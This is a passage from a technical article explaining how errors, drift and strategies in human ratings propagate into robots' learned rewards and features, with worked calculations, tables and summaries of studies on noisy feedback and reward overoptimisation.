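In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the simulated robot so that it could use guidance. A second group of people then taught it, and its learning improved significantly on several measures. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen*, an overview of the project, recommends that a robot also show its intentions, for example by looking at the object it plans to use. A teacher who sees what the robot is about to do can at least tell which action a hint will affect.

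### What does silence mean?

Teachers do not respond to everything a robot does, and which actions they leave without feedback follows a pattern. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), people trained a virtual dog to chase away rats. After each action, they could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

In 125 of 227 training sessions across two studies with volunteers, people usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones. They usually responded to both in another 93 sessions, and mainly to wrong actions in only six. The researchers had recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, where trainers often rely on rewards alone. In three later studies on Mechanical Turk, people responded to both kinds of action in 446 of 519 sessions and used mostly rewards in 59. Whether the screen showed a dog, a robot, a snake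 or an arrow made no significant difference.

Loftin and colleagues worked out what a robot can infer from silence. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the trainer misjudges an action, $\mu^+$ the probability that they stay silent after judging it correct, and $\mu^-$ the probability that they stay silent after judging it wrong. Then

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

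$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

The volunteers misjudged an estimated 8.5 per cent of the actions they responded to. If a trainer with this error rate ignores 10 per cent of the actions they consider correct and 90 per cent of those they consider wrong, silence follows 17 per cent of correct actions and 83 per cent of wrong ones, so it is fairly strong evidence of a mistake. If the trainer ignores 10 per cent of both kinds, silence is equally likely after correct and wrong actions and carries no information about which occurred.

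A person might rate a robot arm's movements only when they like them. The reward model is then trained on many 7s, 8s and 9s and few examples of bad movements. More ratings from the same person wouldn't fill this gap, and the average score would overstate how good the person thinks the arm is.

### The robot's reputation

In the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people gave the same step a positive score on average after bad runs and a negative one after better runs. Asking more people would make these averages more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

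A robot's track record also affects when people step in to correct it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to watch a robot arm place coloured shapes into matching holes. If the arm was about to make a mistake, they could take hold of it and guide it to the right place. Each person supervised 64 attempts. The researchers programmed the arm to succeed without help in 75 per cent of attempts for half the people and 25 per cent for the other half.

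People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot than from a competent one (p < 0.0001), and more likely to give unnecessary corrections to the competent robot (p = 0.017). This is the opposite of the original hypothesis, which was that people would trust a competent robot too much and miss its mistakes, and would correct an incompetent one when it needed no help. Tiredness may explain part of this, because the incompetent robot needed help in 48 of the 64 attempts and the competent one in only 16.

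The experiment measured corrections by hand rather than ratings, so it doesn't show that people would also score a good robot's mistakes more harshly. But people more often let the worse robot's mistakes pass, so a system that treats the absence of a correction as approval would tend to approve the behaviour that most needed correcting.

Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first examples a person sees set the standard for later ones. A person who starts with a clumsy arm might give an average arm an 8, while someone who starts with a graceful arm might give it a 5. There is little direct evidence of anchoring from robot teaching, although the first robot's higher scores in the experiment with whole robots may be an example.

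The virtual-dog experiment has two possible explanations. The step may have looked better to people because they compared it with the bad runs before it, as anchoring would predict. Or they may have judged it the same way as everyone else but praised it more to encourage an improving dog. All participants had seen examples of bad, middling and good dogs before training began, so they knew the full range, which counts somewhat against anchoring. A cleaner test would show people a different dog's bad runs first. If the step still earned extra praise, anchoring would be the better explanation, because the dog being praised would not have improved.

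The Set experiment had a partial safeguard against anchoring. Everyone began with the same board, on which the robot made three selections with no correct cards and no satisfied properties before it found the set. Each participant therefore saw the worst and best possible selections before scoring anything in between, which gave everyone the same reference points for the ends of the scale. Participants still disagreed about partial credit.

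### Why scores change during a session

Scores may drift for several reasons, which don't all push them in the same direction. People may get tired or bored, expect more of a robot that has improved, or change their approach as they learn how the robot responds. Metz and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as dependent on a "human feedback state", which includes the person's knowledge and exhaustion.

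In one of the datasets in *REACT*, by Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with a humanoid robot, which sometimes crossed to their side of the screen to help. Software measured how strongly their facial muscles moved. People reacted more when the robot came over in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. However, the robot came over three times per game in the third and fourth games, but only once per game in the last two, at the end, after clearing its own side.

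In the other dataset, a small robot photographed each of 40 people six times. Before each photograph it performed four actions, telling jokes or changing its pose. Candon and colleagues report that people's expressions became slightly weaker over the session, with low correlations, although they tended to grow stronger during the four actions. They analysed faces rather than scores, so the results show only that people can react differently to similar behaviour later in a session. A robot that inferred ratings from smiles might mistake this decline for disapproval.

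The number of rewards Sophie's teachers gave per action rose over the first three quarters of the training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to get used to the task and give fewer. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping even when Sophie didn't react at once. Other researchers have seen trainers give less feedback as training goes on, so a teacher's belief about whether feedback works may matter as much as the passing of time.

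Trainers also sometimes change strategy during a session. In the first volunteer study by Loftin and colleagues, trainers ended 15 per cent of the sessions with a different strategy from the one they started with. The most common change was from mostly rewarding correct actions to responding to both correct and wrong ones. The researchers suggest that once the dog was getting most things right, the trainers may have begun to punish the remaining mistakes to preserve what it had learned. A program that had learned to treat silence as disapproval would misinterpret these trainers' silence after the change.

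### Is a stricter teacher making an error?

MacGlashan and colleagues regard some of these changes as good teaching. Trainers can gradually praise an action less once the robot has learned it, which saves effort. They can give larger rewards for larger improvements, which shows the robot what matters most. They can also praise a mediocre action while it is still an improvement and punish it later, as animal trainers do when they teach a difficult behaviour in stages.

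COACH can use this information because it treats each score as a judgement relative to the robot's current behaviour. Using COACH, one of the researchers taught their wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, by fading praise and giving larger rewards for larger improvements. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons. The demonstration shows that feedback that changes during training can work well with a suitable algorithm. However, its only trainer knew how the algorithm worked, so it provides little evidence of what an ordinary user would achieve.

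The scores for the virtual dog fit this account only in part. If people scored the advantage of an action, someone whose dog always takes the middling route should give a middling step about zero, because the dog's behaviour hasn't changed. The average was clearly negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep neural networks, describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to what the trainer wants the robot to do. That would explain why middling steps got a negative average after middling runs, but not why they got a positive one after bad runs. People may have combined the two standards, rewarding progress while also penalising a route longer than the one they had asked for. A robot cannot determine from the score alone how much each standard contributed.

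Learning can go wrong even when a trainer follows one standard perfectly. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* finds that the COACH algorithm can behave sub-optimally when the trainer scores the advantage, which is the feedback it was designed for, and also when the trainer scores immediate reward or gives policy feedback. The paper proposes a modified version, E-COACH, and proves that it converges for all three kinds of feedback.

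A systematic deviation is more likely to be useful if the robot can observe its cause. A robot can record its own earlier movements and use them to interpret a stricter score. If the designers store only the movement and its score, that history is lost, and an early 8 and a late 4 for the same path look like a contradiction. A robot usually has no record of how tired its teacher is, or of a better robot the teacher saw the day before.

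Some drift in ratings is also unrelated to teaching. In the button-pressing experiment, most scorers gave a different average rating when they saw the same clips a second time, even though the robot had made no progress to justify a change.

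## How do errors in ratings become errors in a learned reward?

An error in a rating can shrink or grow when the software fits a reward model to the ratings, and again when the robot picks the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. This is easiest to follow in a linear reward model fitted by least squares, because a short formula connects errors in the ratings to errors in the learned weights.

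Suppose a person rates whole movements of the arm that carries coffee past a laptop. The software describes each movement by two features, the arm's clearance from the laptop and the levelness of the cup. It rescales both features to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and subtracts the person's average rating from every rating. The true weights are 1.0 for clearance and 0.6 for levelness, so a movement with one standard deviation more clearance and the same levelness should be rated one point higher.

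### From a slip to a weight

Put the $n$ ratings in a column $r$, the features in a table $X$ with one row per movement, and the errors in a column $\varepsilon$. With the true weights $w$, the ratings are

$$r = Xw + \varepsilon$$

Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the ratings and the model's predictions. The solution is

$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top r$$

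Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\hat w = w + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon$$

The last term is the error in the weights. The product $X^\top\varepsilon$ multiplies the error in each rating by the movement's feature values and adds up the results. Multiplying by $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ then divides by the amount of variation in the features. If clearance and levelness vary independently, $X^\top X$ is roughly $n$ times the identity matrix, so this step roughly divides by $n$.

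Suppose a person means to enter 7 but enters 4 for one of 25 movements. If the arm's clearance in that movement was two standard deviations above average, the slip lowers the clearance weight by 3 × 2 / 25 = 0.24. The same slip on a movement with average clearance leaves that weight unchanged.

Random errors partly cancel out across ratings. If each rating's random error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a weight learned from $n$ ratings has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.4 for 25 ratings when $\sigma$ is 2 points. The difference between the two weights contains two such errors, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.57. The true difference is only 0.4, so if the errors are normally distributed, the robot ranks the two weights in the wrong order about 24 per cent of the time. With 100 ratings, this falls to about 8 per cent.

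The table also shows the result for an error of 1.25 points, roughly the minimum for the button-pressing clips, and for correlated features. For example, an arm that moves slowly on wide detours may also spill less on them, which makes it hard to tell which feature affected the score. If the correlation between the features is $\rho$, the variance of the difference between the weights is $2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))$.

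| Number of ratings | Error 1.25, independent features | Error 2, independent features | Error 2, features correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 26% |
| 400 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the person has to give five times as many ratings to reach the same reliability. A designer can therefore sometimes gain more by showing the person a better mix of movements than by asking for more careful scores.

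Adding features also makes the noise harder to remove. If a linear model with $p$ weights is fitted to $n$ ratings with a typical error of $\sigma$, its typical prediction error for the movements it was trained on is $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$. For 25 ratings with an error of 2 points, that is 0.57 points with two features and 1.8 points with twenty. With twenty features, the model reproduces most of the noise. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but a large one trained on few ratings can also fit the noise.

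### Errors that extra ratings make worse

The formula also holds when the errors are not random. Deducting the same amount from every rating does no harm here, because the software subtracts the average. An error that varies with one of the features directly changes that feature's weight.

For example, the person may find it hard to see the arm on the far side of the desk and, to be safe, give lower scores to movements there. Suppose this lowers a movement's score by 0.6 points for each standard deviation of clearance. The learned weight for clearance then settles at 0.4 instead of 1.0, below the 0.6 for levelness. This error is much smaller than the random error of 2 points, but with it, more ratings make the robot more likely to wrongly weight levelness above clearance. The chance of this is 64 per cent after 25 ratings, 76 per cent after 100 and 92 per cent after 400.

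Random errors have different signs and partly cancel, so $X^\top\varepsilon$ typically grows only with the square root of $n$. Since $X^\top X$ grows with $n$, the ratio between them shrinks as ratings are added. When an error follows a feature, both grow with $n$ and their ratio stays the same. Feedback strategies that give one feature too much or too little credit have this same effect.

### When the steps are in order but the totals are not

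Many learning algorithms add up rewards over time, so the way a person assigns numbers can mislead the robot even if they never rate a worse step above a better one.

Suppose the arm can reach its goal by two routes, each with two steps. The steps of the first route are truly worth 5 and 5, and those of the second are worth 9 and 2, so the second route is better, with a total of 11 against 10. If the person reports every 5 as a 6 but scores the other steps correctly, the steps are still ranked in the right order. But the first route now totals 12, so the robot prefers it to the better route. Scoring every step many more times would not correct this, because the person would make the same error each time.

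A distortion that changes the distances between scores but keeps their order would not affect TAMER, which compares single actions. An algorithm that adds up rewards along a route also needs the distances to be right. If the reported score is always $a + bq$, where $q$ is the true quality and $b$ is positive, routes with the same number of steps are still ranked correctly by total reward. Any curve in the relationship between score and quality can change that ranking.

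Even a constant error in the ratings can change which route gets the higher total when the routes differ in length. Four steps worth 5 each total 20, and six steps worth 3 each total 18. A generous person who adds 2 points to every step raises these totals to 28 and 30, so the longer route now scores higher because it collects more of the extra points. A strict person who subtracts points from every step penalizes longer routes, and a robot trained on their scores may choose a worse route to finish sooner.

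### A stricter rater and a better robot

Drift is most harmful when it coincides with the robot's progress. Suppose the arm passes 10 centimetres from the laptop in its first twenty movements, which deserve a 4, and 30 centimetres from it in the next twenty, which deserve a 7. If the person gets used to good behaviour and scores each of the last twenty movements 4 points too low, the first twenty get a 4 and the last twenty a 3. A reward model fitted to these scores predicts a higher reward for passing closer to the laptop.

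A smaller drift distorts the weight without reversing it. If the person takes off only 2 points, the later movements get a 5, and the extra clearance appears to be worth 1 point instead of 3. The robot may then give clearance less weight than levelness. If the person instead becomes more generous, the benefit looks larger than it is. Most of the scorers who drifted in the button-pressing experiment became more generous, so designers cannot assume that drift always makes progress look smaller.

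The error in the learned reward depends on the order in which the person sees the movements. If the session had mixed close and wide passes throughout, the stricter standard would have lowered both averages by about 2 points, to 2 and 5, and the 3-point gap would have remained. Robots rarely produce such a mixture, because their behaviour changes as they learn.

These calculations assume that the software treats every score as a measure of quality on a fixed scale, which COACH does not.

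### The highest prediction is usually too high

A robot that searches for the highest predicted reward favours behaviour that the model overestimates. Suppose ten paths are equally good, and the model's predictions for them are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten errors is about 1.5 points on average, so the model will overestimate the robot's chosen path by about that much.

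*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for a business analyst who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. The analyst tends to overestimate the chosen project's value, and the overestimate grows with the number of options. According to the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it reaches about two standard deviations with 30 options. A robot arm can choose among far more than 30 paths, but errors for similar paths are not independent, which limits how much the overestimate grows.

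The robot loses reward only when an error lifts a worse path above a better one. If all ten paths are equally good, it loses nothing, however inflated the prediction. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing equals the standard deviation of the errors, the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time, and the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When the spacing is twice as large, the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21. The original article put the two overestimates at only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.

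How much reward the robot loses to these errors depends on how many features it can exploit. In one example, the robot learns its weights from 25 ratings with an error of 2 points. It can choose any movement whose squared feature values add up to 1, so it must trade one feature against another. If the only features are clearance and levelness, the best attainable reward is 1.17, and the robot gets about 93 per cent of it on average. The learned weights often rank the two features in the wrong order, but the resulting trade-off is only slightly off.

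If we add 18 independent features that don't matter to the person, such as the angle of the elbow, their true weights are 0, but noise gives each a learned weight of about 0.4, positive or negative. The robot adjusts its elbow, wrist and speed to increase the reward it predicts from these features, which leaves less scope for improving clearance and levelness. Its predicted reward is about 2.1, but its true reward is about 0.64, little more than half the true reward it could get.

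Predictions also become less reliable further from the movements that the person rated. In the linear model with 25 ratings, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.4 points for a movement one standard deviation from the average and 2 points for a movement five standard deviations away. Maximising predicted reward can lead a robot to choose extreme movements, where the errors are largest.

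### New data from the wrong places

The robot then collects new ratings mainly for the paths it prefers. These ratings tend to lower predictions that are too high, but the robot may never collect another rating for a path whose value it underestimates.

The robot's behaviour also becomes less varied as it learns, which makes further ratings less informative about the reward weights. The standard deviation of a learned weight is $\sigma$ divided by the product of $\sqrt{n}$ and the feature's standard deviation. If the arm's clearance varies half as much as before, the person has to give four times as many ratings to estimate the clearance weight equally well. If the clearance never varies, further ratings provide no information about its weight.

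When the person stops rating, nothing corrects the learned reward's overestimates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) observes that optimising a fixed learned reward almost always raises the learned reward, but not always the true one. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether new feedback solves the problem. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training language models on people's preferences. They trained a small language model to answer instructions and used a larger reward model in place of human judges, so they knew the "true" reward of every answer. In each of four rounds, the larger model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. After each round of comparisons, a smaller reward model learned from them, and the language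 model was then trained to give answers that the smaller model scored highly.

Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, because each new set of comparisons covered the kind of answers the language model had learned to give. With most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design Wolf and colleagues tried.

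The larger model judged by a fixed standard, unlike a person, so the experiment shows that optimisation can exploit a reward model's mistakes even when the feedback is consistent. It doesn't show how much worse noisy human feedback would make the problem. Collecting new data is also harder for a robot that needs a person to watch every movement than for a language model.

### Simulated teachers with adjustable errors

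Researchers can measure the effect of feedback noise by programming a simulated teacher to give correct ratings and then adding errors of a chosen size to them.

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, simulated a teacher who gave binary feedback. The teacher judged each of a robot's actions as correct or wrong, and every judgement had the same chance of being false. In one task, the robot sorted eight objects by placing them on the left or right of a table. In the other, it found its way through a maze. The researchers ran 1,000 training sessions for each condition and reported how many steps it took for 99 per cent of sessions to reach the required performance.

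| Wrong judgements | Steps, sorting | Steps, maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | not reached | not reached |

If a correct action earns +1 and the judgement is false with probability $p$, the average feedback for that action is $1-2p$. This average is 0.8 at 10 per cent errors, 0.4 at 30 per cent and 0 at 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, correct and wrong actions get the same average feedback, so no amount of training helps. Averaging out the noise should take about nine times as many judgements at 30 per cent errors as at 10 per cent. In the simulation, learning took 4.6 times as many steps for sorting and 6.5 times as many for the maze, probably because some of the steps at 10 per cent went into trying out actions rather than overcoming noise.

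People who judged the button-pressing clips agreed with themselves often enough to suggest an error rate of about 14 per cent, towards the easier end of this range. But Najar and colleagues drew each error independently, whereas a person may keep making the same mistake.

Wrong judgements did much less harm when the simulated teacher also gave correct gestures for the intended action, even though the robot had to work out what the gestures meant. With 30 per cent of judgements wrong, adding gestures cut the number of steps from 4,065 to 643 for sorting and from 5,681 to 135 for the maze. Adding a programmed reward for success to the binary judgements made no significant difference, since the teacher already commented on every step.

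In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback: numerical ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, values for groups of similar states and actions (which they call descriptive feedback), and comparisons between such groups. They tested each kind in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and cars on a motorway. To generate the ratings, they calculated the true reward of each of 10,000 short stretches of behaviour and divided the range of rewards into ten equal bins, scored from 1 to 10.

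The researchers then replaced each rating with a random draw from a bell curve centred on it and cut off at 1 and 10. They set the width of the curve to $10\beta$ points and varied $\beta$ from 0.1 to 3. At $\beta = 0.1$, a rating from the middle of the scale is off by about 1 point, slightly less than the minimum error estimated for people scoring the button-pressing robot. The error grows to about 2 points at $\beta = 0.25$ and about 2.5 at $\beta = 0.5$.

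Cutting off the curve also adds a systematic error. At $\beta = 0.5$, noise can only lower the rating of a stretch of behaviour that deserves a 10, and its average rating falls to about 6.6. One that deserves a 1 averages about 4.4. The average ratings stay in order but cover less than a quarter of the original range. At the highest noise levels, the draws are nearly uniform and carry almost no information about the behaviour.

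As noise increased, the learned rewards generally correlated less well with the true reward. The correlation dropped more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptive feedback, which challenges the idea that comparisons are always more robust to noise. Yet the robots often still performed well when the reward model had become much less accurate. Moderate noise sometimes improved their performance, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the model from relying too much on tiny differences between similar movements.

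Even without noise, an accurate reward model did not always lead to good performance in these experiments. A four-legged robot performed poorly although its learned reward correlated well with the true reward, while a humanoid came close to expert performance with a lower correlation. A correlation measured on old data may miss errors in situations the robot reaches later, and it does not distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. To find out whether noisy ratings are good enough, designers therefore need to test the robot's behaviour as well as the reward model.

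Learning is robust to noise partly because of the amount of data. In the linear example, 10,000 ratings with an error of 2 points would determine each weight to within about 0.02. A person who rated clips as fast as the participants in the button-pressing experiment would need nearly 25 hours to give that many. When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, learning from ratings became noticeably worse, while learning from comparisons declined less. They caution that the ratings may have been at a disadvantage in this test because the software had set the ten bins using the full dataset. The noise experiments also used only three runs per noise level, which is few for a method whose results vary between runs.

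In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021), a small simulated car followed a set path through a house, and its teacher wanted it to keep away from doors. At every step, the car chose one of 64 short trajectories. The teacher's program calculated the loss, which is how much worse the choice was than the best one, and named the best trajectory whenever the loss exceeded 1. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the loss, with standard deviations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and ran ten trials at each level.

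More noise led to a higher final loss and more corrections. Some of the extra corrections may have happened because noise alone pushed the loss over the threshold of 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would raise a loss of zero above that threshold about 16 per cent of the time, so the teacher would sometimes correct a perfect choice. The car still drove well at that noise level. In a further test with a standard deviation of 2, it followed the path but ignored the teacher's particular wish about the doors. A designer who checked only whether the car reached the end of the path would have missed this failure.

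Schmittle and colleagues also proved a limit on the total loss over $T$ steps. If $\bar\Delta_t(a)$ is the teacher's true loss for action $a$ at step $t$, $a_t$ the robot's choice and $a_t^*$ the best action, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\bar\Delta_t(a_t)-\bar\Delta_t(a_t^*)\big) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,O(\sqrt{T})$$

$\alpha$ measures how informative the feedback is, from 1 for perfect feedback down towards 0. After $T$ steps, the average extra loss per step shrinks in proportion to $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$, so feedback that is half as informative needs four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the action favoured by the feedback is always an improvement, even if it is not the best action. A systematic error can violate this assumption. A designer cannot calculate $\alpha$ in practice because it depends on the teacher's hidden preferences.

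### What Gaussian noise leaves out

A simulated teacher that adds independent Gaussian noise to the correct answer makes mistakes that mostly cancel out. It has no drift, personal scale or feedback strategy. Metz and colleagues call their noise model simple and recommend fitting future versions to measurements of real people.

Gaussian noise mostly causes mistakes between options of similar value, where they do less damage to the learned reward. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) adds independent noise to the value of each option and notes that this often reverses the order of two nearly equal options but almost never of two very different ones. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 1.25 points, two movements that truly differ by 1 point are ranked in the wrong order about 29 per cent of the time, while two that differ by 6 points are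 reversed only about 3 times in 10,000. Real people can also click the wrong button or misunderstand the task, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate such errors. Errors of this kind can reverse large differences as easily as small ones, so they do much more damage to a reward model.

Some simulations include more human weaknesses. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a simulated teacher who judges movements as good or bad with some randomness, is short-sighted, makes outright mistakes and skips some judgements. The settings for mistakes and skipped judgements are both 10 per cent in the milder version, and 20 and 25 per cent in the harsher one. The simulated teacher skips judgements at random, whereas many of the volunteers who trained a virtual dog stayed silent mainly after wrong actions.

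In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the movements of simulated robots in two tasks. They often gave different ratings to movements with nearly the same programmed reward, which a simulated teacher would have rated alike. Robots trained on these human ratings still performed only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ones. This suggests that robots can tolerate some noise in ratings, but eight participants are too few to show how common harmful systematic errors are. The experiment also measured success by the programmed reward, which may differ from what the participants wanted.

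## Can a person teach a robot a feature without giving exact values?

If a robot learns a feature from faulty labels, every reward built on that feature has the same faults. Suppose a person labels many positions of a robot arm by how close its hand is to a laptop, from 0 for far away to 1 for directly above. Regression trains a neural network to reproduce these labels. If the label for one corner of the laptop is too low and few labels from nearby positions offset it, the learned feature will be too low there.

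The learned feature $\hat\phi$ is the true feature $\phi$ plus an error $\delta$, and the reward multiplies both by the feature's weight $w$:

$$w\,\hat\phi(s) = w\,\phi(s) + w\,\delta(s)$$

With a weight of −3, a feature value that is 0.2 too low makes the corner look 0.6 points better than it is. The person can rate whole movements afterwards, but in a linear reward these ratings only change the weight $w$, which scales every feature value by the same factor. If the learned feature is 0 above the corner, no weight on it will keep the arm away.

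Errors in a feature also make it look less important. If they are unrelated to the true values and to the other features, least squares shrinks the weight by a factor of about

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(\phi)}{\operatorname{var}(\phi)+\operatorname{var}(\delta)}$$

For example, if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, the factor is 0.8, so the robot learns a weight of −2.4 instead of −3. More ratings of movements don't correct this, because the errors are in the feature's values.

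Because a label error can last through many later tasks, it makes sense to look for ways to teach a feature without exact values.

### Yes-or-no labels

Bobu and colleagues teach robots perceptual concepts, which are features with values from 0 to 1, such as whether a mug is upright or near a plate. They ask the person only for a 1 or a 0. They tested nine such concepts, with a program answering in place of a person.

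The network is trained as a classifier, so its output estimates the probability that the person would answer 1. Suppose someone calls a mug "near" when it is within about 15 centimetres of the plate, but their limit varies from one answer to the next with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. They will answer 1 for 84 per cent of mugs at 12 centimetres and 16 per cent of mugs at 18 centimetres, and with enough answers the network will learn values of 0.84 and 0.16. The in-between values come from the person's inconsistency. A perfectly consistent person would teach a step from 1 to 0 at 15 centimetres, and any slope in the learned concept would come from the network's smoothing.

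To test the effect of mistakes, Bobu and colleagues flipped 0, 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the simulated answers. They measured accuracy on 20,000 new states, half of them positive, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, but for most concepts the fall was severe only when 25 or 50 per cent of the answers were flipped.

Random flips weaken the answers but don't reverse them unless more than half are wrong, as with the simulated teacher who judged a robot's actions as correct or wrong. At 25 per cent noise, the flips compress values between 0 and 1 into the range from 0.25 to 0.75, but a value above 0.5 stays above 0.5. So with unlimited answers, a classifier that divides yes from no at 0.5 would be as accurate as before. Accuracy falls at 25 per cent noise because there are too few answers to average out the noise. In a related test of different kinds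 of question, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 answers per concept.

The people who judged the button-pressing clips as good or bad were wrong an estimated 14 per cent of the time or so, which is more noise than most concepts tolerated but less than the amount that ruined them. People may make fewer mistakes with concepts like uprightness, because it is probably easier to judge whether a mug is upright than whether a robot's movement is good.

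The same error rate does more harm when positive examples are rare. For seven of the nine concepts, randomly generated scenes included on average only 8 positive examples for every 100 negative ones. At that ratio, about 74 of every 1,000 scenes should be labelled yes. If 10 per cent of the labels are flipped, about 67 of those scenes are still labelled yes, but so are about 93 that should be labelled no, which makes more than half of the yes labels wrong.

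The person can arrange the objects themselves, so that they provide as many positive examples as negative ones. In the simulations, this worked much better than random scenes for most concepts, but arranging objects takes a person longer than answering a question. Alternatively, the software can choose the scenes, for example those for which the current concept predicts a value close to 0.5. A person is also most likely to waver on these scenes. Flipping labels at random doesn't reproduce this pattern, because a real person will rarely call a mug at the far end of the table "near" but may well contradict themselves about one 15 centimetres away. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that random flips may be a poor model of human mistakes and that they still need to test concepts taught by real people.

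A person can also help without labelling any scenes. Bobu and colleagues had the software ask whether the concept concerns a single object, whether it depends on absolute or relative position, and whether the objects' sizes matter. The software used the answers to drop irrelevant inputs, and it learned all nine concepts considerably faster. But if the person says that size doesn't matter when it does, the software loses information that correct labels can't restore, however many the person gives.

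### From a few hundred answers to 80,000 labels

During a task, the robot's camera gives it a point cloud, a set of points on the surfaces of visible objects. Learning a concept directly from point clouds would require far more labels than a person could reasonably give. Bobu and colleagues therefore first train a small network on the exact positions, orientations and sizes that a simulator provides. This network then labels 80,000 simulated scenes, and a larger network learns from those labels to recognise the concept in point clouds.

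With 200 scenes arranged by the simulated person, the larger network classified at least 80 per cent of the test scenes correctly. A network trained on point clouds with only the original answers eventually reached about 80 per cent for "near" and two versions of "above". For the other six concepts, which depend on how the objects are turned, it did barely better than chance.

Nobody checks the 80,000 labels the small network produces, so if it is right 80 per cent of the time, the larger network trains on about 16,000 wrong ones. The small network also mislabels the same kind of scene in the same way every time, so the larger network learns the mistake instead of averaging it out. A random slip in one of the person's few hundred answers can therefore become a systematic error in the robot's concept.

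Bobu and colleagues also tested how well a robot can use a learned concept to decide where to put an object. In 1,000 scenes where the concept did not hold, their software moved the object to the position where the learned concept predicted the highest value. For most concepts, more than half of the new positions satisfied the true concept. A concept that does well on test scenes can still lead to bad placements because, as with rewards, searching for the highest prediction favours positions that the network overestimates.

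### Leading the arm from high to low

A person who gives yes-or-no labels doesn't tell the robot how near the mug is. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues introduced feature traces to teach how strongly a feature is present. A person makes a feature trace by guiding the robot through a sequence of states in which the feature's value only decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person takes hold of the arm, places its hand above the middle of the laptop and pulls it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from different heights while the software records the arm's positions.

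The robot can ask for traces when it detects that it lacks a feature. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from the laptop, but the robot has features only for the cup's tilt and the height above the table. The software estimates how well these two features explain the push. If they explain it poorly, the arm stops and the person teaches the missing feature. The robot then uses the original push to adjust the new feature's weight.

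The software turns each trace into pairs of states. The earlier state in a pair should have the higher feature value. For two states $s$ and $s'$, the network's current values give the probability that $s$ has the higher one through a softmax:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\hat\phi(s)}}{e^{\hat\phi(s)}+e^{\hat\phi(s')}}$$

If the two values are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If $s$ is 1 higher, it is 73 per cent, and if $s$ is 2 higher, it is 88 per cent. Training then minimises the ordering loss

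$$L_{\text{ord}} = -\sum_{\text{ordered pairs}} \log P(s \succ s')$$

A pair contributes 0.69 to this loss if its values are equal, 0.31 if the earlier state is 1 higher and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. The loss for a pair in the wrong order is finite, so the network can reverse the order of one pair to fit many others. This matters because people can't keep a trace perfectly monotonic.

The ordering loss alone would allow one trace to run from 10 to 6 and another from 3 to 1, although both begin above the laptop and end at a comfortable distance. Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that all traces start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest. They pair each start with every other start and each end with every other end, and add a second loss:

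$$L_{\text{equal}} = -\sum_{\text{equal pairs}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

A pair contributes 1.39 to this loss when its two values are equal, and 1.63 when they differ by 1. The researchers also tried penalising the distance between the values directly, but this gave worse results. The total loss is

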